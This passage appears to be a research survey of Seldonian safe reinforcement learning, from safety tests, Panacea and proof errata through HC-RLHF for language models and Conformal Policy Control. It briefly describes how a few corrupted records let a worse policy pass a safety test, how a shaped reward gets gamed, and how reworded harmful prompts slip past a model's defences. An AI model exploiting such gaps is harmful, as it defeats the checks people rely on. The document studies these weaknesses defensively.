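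The reasoning is similar to that of the basic safety test, but each data point is a whole task instead of a record. Suppose a designer tests a finished policy on 300 simulated patients not used in training, and it averages 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Hoeffding's inequality at δ = 0.05 gives a margin of 0.07, so the average over all patients from that source should be at least 0.73. The sample size is the number of patients, so simulating each of them for another year would measure their own results more precisely but add little information about patients outside the sample.

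Some patients could still do very badly even if the average is 0.73. Kostas and colleagues allow for various definitions of safety, and a user might care more about how many patients stay above a minimum score. If all 300 do, one can conclude with 95% confidence that at least 99% of new patients will too. This conclusion again does not cover patients from a different source, such as children when the sample contained only adults.

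### Corrupted records

All these methods assume that the logged data are accurate. Real logs contain errors from faulty insulin pumps, misread doctors' notes and occasionally deliberate tampering. Ozisik and Thomas showed in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) that a few corrupted records can void the guarantees of some Seldonian methods and let a worse policy pass the safety test.

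Their more robust algorithm, Panacea, reduces any importance weight above a cap to the cap itself, which limits the influence of every record, genuine or corrupted. The user specifies the largest number of corrupted records the data might contain and how much inflation of the lower bound is acceptable, and Panacea calculates the cap.

With 1,500 genuine records, up to 50 corrupted ones, a permitted inflation of 0.1 and a δ of 0.05, Ozisik and Thomas's formula caps the weights at about 3. The cap has little effect in the two-step drug example, where the largest weight is 3.24, but in the ten-step version Panacea would cut a weight of 357 to 3. Patients who got A every time should account for 35% of the new policy's results, but after capping they would account for about 0.3%. The estimate would fall so far that the clinic would keep its old policy. Panacea protects against corruption by discounting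 much of the evidence for change, and it discounts the most when the new policy differs most from the old one.

Ozisik and Thomas tested Panacea on a small grid-world, where a program learns to reach a corner, and on the diabetes simulator. They ran 750 trials with 1,500 genuine records each. Under ordinary importance sampling without Panacea, a policy worse than the current one passed the safety test once the data included 49 corrupted records, about 3% of the total. With Panacea and a permitted inflation of 0.1, the worse policy never passed in either task.

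They also tried weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights and usually needs less data. Its estimates were more accurate, but one corrupted record was enough to let the worse policy pass. With Panacea at a strict setting of 0.01, it took 65 corrupted records in the diabetes simulator, and the worse policy never passed in the grid-world. At a setting of 1, Panacea gave no protection in the diabetes simulator, where one record was again enough.

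The number of corrupted records is the hardest input to supply, since a clinic that knew exactly which ones were bad would delete them. Ozisik and Thomas suggest using known error rates where these exist, which seems workable for misread notes but much less so for tampering. The published paper includes a plain warning, requested in the meta-review on its NeurIPS page, that a mathematical guarantee doesn't replace medical oversight.

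### Errors in the proofs

A guarantee can also fail because of a mathematical error, which a user would struggle to notice. If a faulty bound doubled the true failure rate from 5% to 10%, ten independent runs would still all succeed about 35% of the time.

Thomas's publication list links to errata for three papers on bounds. One is *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015) by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, from the work that led to the Seldonian framework. The other two are a 2019 paper with Erik Learned-Miller on tail risk and a 2021 paper on bounding averages from small samples. An erratum doesn't mean a paper's main theorem is false, but mistakes can spread because later papers in this research use earlier results. For example, UnO's lower bound on tail risk relies on a result by Thomas and Learned-Miller.

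Computers can check proofs more strictly than reviewers do. In *Mechanizing Soundness of Off-Policy Evaluation*, Yeager, Moss and colleagues (2022) wrote a proof in HOL4, software that verifies every logical step. The proof covers importance sampling and using a concentration inequality, such as Hoeffding's, to turn the estimates into a confidence interval. It also extends the standard result to problems that mix discrete quantities, such as which drug to give, with continuous ones, such as the dose.

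Writing such a proof requires stating every assumption, but the proof can't establish that a hospital's data satisfy them. It also doesn't show that a piece of software implements the mathematics correctly. SPIN's forecasts and Panacea's caps rest on separate arguments, which this proof doesn't verify.

### How far to trust the underlying methods

Jordan and Nota asked more broadly whether reinforcement learning researchers have good grounds for what they believe about their algorithms. In *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Jordan, Chandak and colleagues argue that inconsistent results come from flawed ways of measuring performance. Researchers often tune an algorithm at length and report its best score, so a user learns little about how it would perform without that tuning. The paper's procedure treats the choice of settings as part of the algorithm,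 combines results across tasks and attaches confidence intervals to them. The SPIN experiments similarly averaged over 1,000 settings per algorithm instead of showing the best one.

If two algorithms differ by half a standard deviation on one task with one choice of settings, it takes about 31 runs of each to get a 95% margin of error as small as the difference. If they differ by a tenth of a standard deviation, it takes about 770. Jordan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research* that rigorous benchmarking often requires more computing time than researchers have, and that the field needs another kind of experiment alongside it.

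Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, identified a problem with policy gradient methods without needing a benchmark. These methods are meant to adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that most increases some objective. The usual objective discounts later rewards, so a reward at step t counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, with γ between 0 and 1. The correct update discounts the rewards that follow each decision and also multiplies the contribution of the decision at step t by γᵗ. Many popular algorithms leave out this multiplication by γᵗ.

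Researchers had wondered whether the shortened update was the gradient of some other sensible objective. Nota and Thomas proved that in general it isn't the gradient of anything. In their example, an agent earns a reward of 1 if it makes the right choice twice in a row. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of the right choices, controlled by the parameters θ₁ and θ₂, and let p₁′ and p₂′ be their slopes. The shortened update is

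change in θ₁ ∝ γ p₁′p₂
change in θ₂ ∝ p₁p₂′

For any smooth function, differentiating by θ₁ and then θ₂ gives the same result as the reverse order. Here the two results are γp₁′p₂′ and p₁′p₂′, which differ whenever γ is below 1, so this update cannot be the gradient of any function.

The consequences can be bad. In another of their examples, the agent must use the same probabilities in every state, and these are the rewards for always choosing one action:

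| | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First reward | +1 | −1 |
| Second reward | −2 | +2 |
| Third reward | +100 | −100 |
| Total | +99 | −99 |

With γ = 0, only the first reward counts and the correct update favours action 1. The shortened update also gives full weight to the second decision. Action 2 is better by 4 at the second decision and worse by only 2 at the first, so the update pushes the agent towards action 2 until it has the worst possible policy, with or without discounting. Nota and Thomas chose γ = 0 for simplicity, but similar examples exist for values like 0.99 when the task is long enough.

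They then checked the eight policy gradient algorithms in stable-baselines, a widely used code library. All eight omitted the outer factor, and only one of the accompanying papers acknowledged the omission. Two papers made false claims about gradients.

In October 2026 Nota and Thomas corrected some of their mathematical statements but kept the main result. That result applies to the basic update with exact values. It doesn't prove that any complete algorithm in the library will fail, because those algorithms include other changes. In a Seldonian algorithm, a flawed update would lead to more NSFs, as a poor search does in RobinHood, but the guarantee would still hold.

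Nota and Thomas leave open the question of why methods that omit the factor work well in practice. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the shortened update as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted total reward. On that view, discounting introduces bias but makes the estimates less noisy.

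## Reward design, language models and use by others

Nota and Thomas showed that a flawed update can produce a bad policy even when the reward is right, but often the reward itself is the problem. A program offered 100 points for reaching a goal might almost never get there, and so learn very little. A common fix is to add auxiliary rewards for things that look like progress. In *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) built a grid-world where this fix goes wrong. It gives 50 points for entering the centre square, so a program that simply adds up its rewards can learn to circle the centre and never reach the goal.

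Their method, BARFI, learns how far to trust such hints. It has two levels. At the inner level, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on a blended reward:

blended reward = φ₁ + φ₂ × original reward + φ₃ × auxiliary reward

The outer level scores the resulting policy on the original reward alone, then adjusts the three φ terms to raise that score. These terms can vary from one situation to another. If a hint leads to bad policies, φ₃ can fall to zero or below. In the grid-world, BARFI learned to penalise the program for entering the centre. The outer level also favours blended rewards that work with a small discount factor, because they give the program quick feedback on whether an action was good.

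BARFI adjusts the φ terms by computing how a small change in them would alter the policy at the end of training. It uses the fact that the update is zero once training has settled. If φ changes slightly, the policy must shift by just enough to bring the update back to zero, and BARFI solves for that shift. This avoids storing every training step, which would take a lot of memory.

Gupta and colleagues tested BARFI on CartPole, where a program balances a pole on a moving cart. The hints rewarded actions that matched either an effective policy (good hints) or a poor one (bad hints).

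| Method | Score with good hints | Score with bad hints |
|---|---|---|
| BARFI | 487 | 476 |
| Adding the rewards together | 499 | 9 |
| Potential-based shaping | 9 | 500 |

BARFI was the only method that did well in both columns, though it came first in neither. This consistency matters to a designer who can't tell a good hint from a bad one. The comparison put potential-based shaping, an older method that rewards changes in the hint from step to step, at a disadvantage. Its proof of safety covers only hints that depend on the situation alone, and the hints tested here also depended on the action.

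BARFI has no safety test and no δ, and it relies on the original reward being right.

### HC-RLHF: a safety test for language models

Nobody can write down a simple reward for a good reply from a language model, so developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They ask people which of two replies is better, fit a reward model to the answers, and train the language model to score well on it. A single reward model has to trade helpfulness against harmlessness, so in 2023 Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF, which scores helpfulness with a reward model and harmfulness with a separate cost model. Training maximises the average reward while trying to keep the average cost at or below zero.

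Safe RLHF gives no probability that the finished model meets the cost limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method, HC-RLHF, that does. Schwarzer and Austin Hoag were among the co-authors, and Thomas supervised the work jointly with Scott Niekum, also at UMass.

Both scoring models learn from comparisons. If the cost model gives two replies to the same prompt costs of 3 and 1, the predicted probability that a person would call the first one more harmful is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88%. The behavioural constraint is

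g = average cost of the model's replies − τ

where τ is the highest average cost that the user will accept.

HC-RLHF then follows the usual Seldonian steps, with prompts as its data. It trains the candidate under a deliberately pessimistic constraint:

average cost + K × standard deviation of the cost ≤ τ

K depends on δ, the size of each training batch and the number of prompts in the safety test. For example, with batches of 64 replies, a safety test of 4,000 prompts and a δ of 0.1, K is about 0.69, so training aims for an average cost about 0.69 standard deviations below the threshold. The safety test needs a margin of only about 0.02 standard deviations. Chittepu and colleagues make the training margin so large because the algorithm repeatedly checks its costs on the same data, which could easily make its estimates overconfident.

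In the safety test, the candidate model answers the held-out prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and the algorithm applies the usual t-test to the scores. If the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", the developer can keep the old model.

### What the experiments found

Chittepu and colleagues checked the failure rate with the smallest of their three language models, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They set τ = 0 and δ = 0.1 and ran 30 trials with a training set of 1,000. HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model. If the trials were independent, this would put a 95% upper limit of about 9.5% on the true failure rate, just inside the permitted 10%. That limit is too optimistic, because the training sets were bootstrap resamples from one pool of data rather than independent draws from the population.

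Every candidate also passed the safety test. The experiment would have produced the same 30 models without the test, so it is evidence for the pessimistic training but little evidence for the test, which provides the guarantee. Chittepu and colleagues do not report a comparable figure for Safe RLHF, which might have done just as well at this threshold.

Chittepu and colleagues compared the two methods at five thresholds (0, −4, −7, −9 and −12), using a model with three billion parameters, 72,000 training samples and 4,000 more for the safety test. HC-RLHF produced a safe model at all five. Safe RLHF did so at the first three but not at −9 and −12, the two strictest. That's plausible, since a method that aims exactly at the limit will sometimes miss it. But they ran only one trial, which they acknowledge is too few to establish a failure rate.

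They also asked GPT-4 to compare replies from the two three-billion-parameter models:

| Comparison | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, 100 prompts | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Harmlessness, 100 prompts | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Prompts from eight safety categories | 28% | 55% | 17% |

The helpfulness result is fairly clear. The harmlessness result is borderline, because two equally harmless models would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time. Still, GPT-4's judgments are better evidence than the higher win rates that Chittepu and colleagues got from their own reward model, since both methods had used that model in training.

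### What the HC-RLHF guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to the average cost, so individual replies can still be harmful and could include instructions for a serious crime. If 95 replies have a cost of −5 and five have a cost of 20, the average is −3.75, well below zero.

The safety test also measures the average of the cost model's scores, not actual harm. If the cost model underrates some kind of harmful reply, the test will too, and adding held-out prompts won't help because the same cost model scores every reply. Training makes this worse because it favors replies with high reward and low cost scores, including harmful replies that the cost model underrates.

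Another problem is that HC-RLHF's cost scale may have no fixed zero point. Safe RLHF trains its cost model with extra terms that raise the costs of harmful replies and lower those of harmless ones. HC-RLHF drops these terms and learns only from differences between replies. Adding 5 to every cost would fit the human comparisons equally well, but it could make a passing model fail the safety test. Without a fixed zero point, an average cost of 0 doesn't correspond to any definite level of harm. A user could avoid this by requiring the new model's average cost to be no higher than the old model's on the same prompts, because the added constant would cancel out.

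The printed algorithm also mistakenly compares the bound on the average cost with 0 instead of τ, so it matches the proof only when τ = 0. With τ = −12, a model with an average cost of −1 could pass. Subtracting τ from each cost before the test fixes this.

The guarantee assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts as in the data. Chittepu and colleagues admit that people may reword harmful requests to get past the model's defences. Reweighting known groups, as Shifty does, wouldn't help much, since an attacker can invent a kind of prompt that isn't in the data.

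### Moving the tradeoff to inference time

Two of the HC-RLHF authors, Chittepu and Niekum, worked on a cheaper approach without Thomas. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, leave the language model unchanged and alter how it picks a reply. Their method, LARA, can generate several replies and choose the one with the highest value of

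reward − λ × cost

Suppose one reply has a reward of 8 and a cost of 5, and another has a reward of 6 and a cost of 0. The first scores higher when λ = 0 (8 to 6), but the second does when λ = 0.5 (6 to 5.5). In the underlying theory, the average cost never rises as λ increases, so LARA can find the right λ by binary search on a small set of prompts.

LARA belongs to the same line of work as HC-RLHF but doesn't use its guarantee. Like Safe RLHF, it constrains the expected cost, and it has no held-out test that could return NSF. The LARA paper also mentions RAD, another 2026 method from Chittepu and colleagues, which addresses rare but very harmful replies more directly by constraining the distribution of costs instead of only the average.

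### The Seldonian Toolkit

The easiest way for people outside the laboratory to try a Seldonian algorithm is to use the free software that Hoag, Kostas and colleagues presented in *Seldonian Toolkit* at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2023. They justify the toolkit by arguing that doctors and hiring managers know what unsafe or unfair behaviour means in their work, but someone else usually builds the software.

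The toolkit has three parts: a graphical interface where users write constraints by dragging blocks into a formula, an Engine that trains and tests a model, and an Experiments library that measures how much the constraints reduce accuracy and how much more data they require. In a demonstration with invented house prices, the constraint required similar accuracy in two zip codes. Ordinary linear regression always violated this constraint and the Seldonian model never did, but the Seldonian model was less accurate and needed about 1,000 records before the Engine returned a model.

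The Engine works with models that have a fixed set of adjustable parameters, such as neural networks. According to the Seldonian Toolkit website, it doesn't support random forests or support vector machines, which are popular choices for the tabular data that banks and universities hold.

The documented users are mostly students. Six groups of UMass graduate students were trying the toolkit when Hoag and colleagues wrote their paper, and a student competition followed in 2023. One winning entry, *Example: Fairness in student course completion based on student data*, by Yerawar, Reddy and Pimpalkhute, used records of 32,593 students at the Open University in Britain to predict who would pass a course, with fairness constraints on gender, disability and previous education. With the constraint on previous education, the Seldonian model performed almost as well as ordinary logistic regression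 and stayed within the fairness limits, which logistic regression often broke. Another winner, Lacy's *Example: Fairness for Breast Cancer Recurrence Prediction*, presented a model meant to be fair to women before and after menopause.

These entries show that people who didn't invent the method can run it on real records. But they are tutorials, and neither the Open University nor a hospital was using the models. The laboratory itself came closer to practical use in a project on warning systems for partly automated cars. Thomas reported that human trials were under way around the time of the *Science* paper.

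### Research beyond the group

*Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021), by Harsh Satija, Thomas, Joelle Pineau and Romain Laroche, was a collaboration with researchers outside UMass. It requires a new policy to do at least as well as the old one on each of several goals, with high probability. A basic Seldonian algorithm accepts or rejects a whole policy, but the paper's algorithm can keep the new policy close to the old one in situations with few records and change it more where data is plentiful. A hospital could then improve its treatment of common cases without waiting for enough data on rare ones.

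*Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) applies the framework to a different problem, in which a program must cooperate with teammates it hasn't trained with. It cites *Multi-Objective SPIBB*. *SNPL* (2025) extends Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh's 2015 algorithm from one outcome to several, keeps its split between learning and testing data, and uses the result as a baseline for a new method that learns and evaluates policies simultaneously. This comparison required implementing the algorithm, so it is more than a passing citation, but it is still use within research.

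### Conformal Policy Control

The most detailed outside comparison is in *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Genentech, Johns Hopkins and New York University. Their method starts with a safe policy and a more ambitious, untested one. It blends the two by capping how much more likely the blend can be than the safe policy to take any given action.

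Suppose the safe policy picks action A 90% of the time and B 10%, while the ambitious policy picks A 20% and B 80%. A cap of 2 first limits each action to twice its probability under the safe policy, so B falls from 0.8 to 0.2 while A stays at 0.2. The two are then rescaled to add up to 1, which gives a blended policy that picks each action half the time. If B breaks a rule half the time and A never does, the violation rate is 5% under the safe policy, 40% under the ambitious one and 25% under the blend. The method estimates the blend's rate by reweighting the safe policy's records, and raises the cap until the estimate, plus an allowance for the next case, reaches the user's limit.

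Unlike a Seldonian guarantee, Prinster and colleagues' guarantee limits the expected violation rate, averaged over the data used to set the cap. With a limit of 5%, half of all possible datasets could lead to a policy with a 10% violation rate if the other half led to 0%. A Seldonian algorithm with the same limit and δ = 0.05 could return a policy above 5% in at most one run in 20, but that policy's rate could be 6% or 60%. Prinster and colleagues conclude that neither guarantee is always stronger.

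The average guarantee usually needs a smaller margin. In a test on medical question answering, a related method from the same paper kept more true statements than one with a high-probability guarantee, while still keeping the share of false statements within the target. When deciding on a single dangerous product, though, a regulator would probably prefer to know that this particular product is unlikely to exceed the limit.

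Prinster and colleagues also object that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the model it returns but can't regulate a model that someone else trained. This is true of the standard algorithms. A hospital could run the safety test on any supplier's model, since the test needs only a fixed model and fresh data, but the test offers no way to make a failing model safer.

But the objection doesn't apply to the Seldonian framework as a whole, which specifies the probability an algorithm must achieve and leaves the method open. Candidate selection could choose a cap using one part of the data, and the safety test could check the blended policy on the rest. That would regulate a supplier's model with a Seldonian guarantee, but it would require splitting the data, which Prinster and colleagues avoid.

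To use their method, the user needs a policy already known to be safe enough and the probabilities that both policies assign to each action, which a company selling access to its model may not reveal. The theorem adds a term to the user's limit that depends on how much the cap would change if one record changed. It also assumes exact weights, which require too much computation, so the experiments use estimates.

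*Conformal Policy Control* cites RobinHood, SPIN and Shifty as extensions of the Seldonian framework. Like that framework, it aims to let users state the risk they will accept, but it builds on a separate statistical tradition and does not use Thomas's algorithms.

### Public advocacy

Thomas testified on the subject before a US House of Representatives task force on artificial intelligence in 2020, and Brun gave a talk on it to federal funding agencies in 2021. On his AI safety website, Thomas warns that his co-authors, collaborators and funders may not share the views he presents there. The funders he listed around the time of the *Science* paper included Adobe and the Army Research Office.
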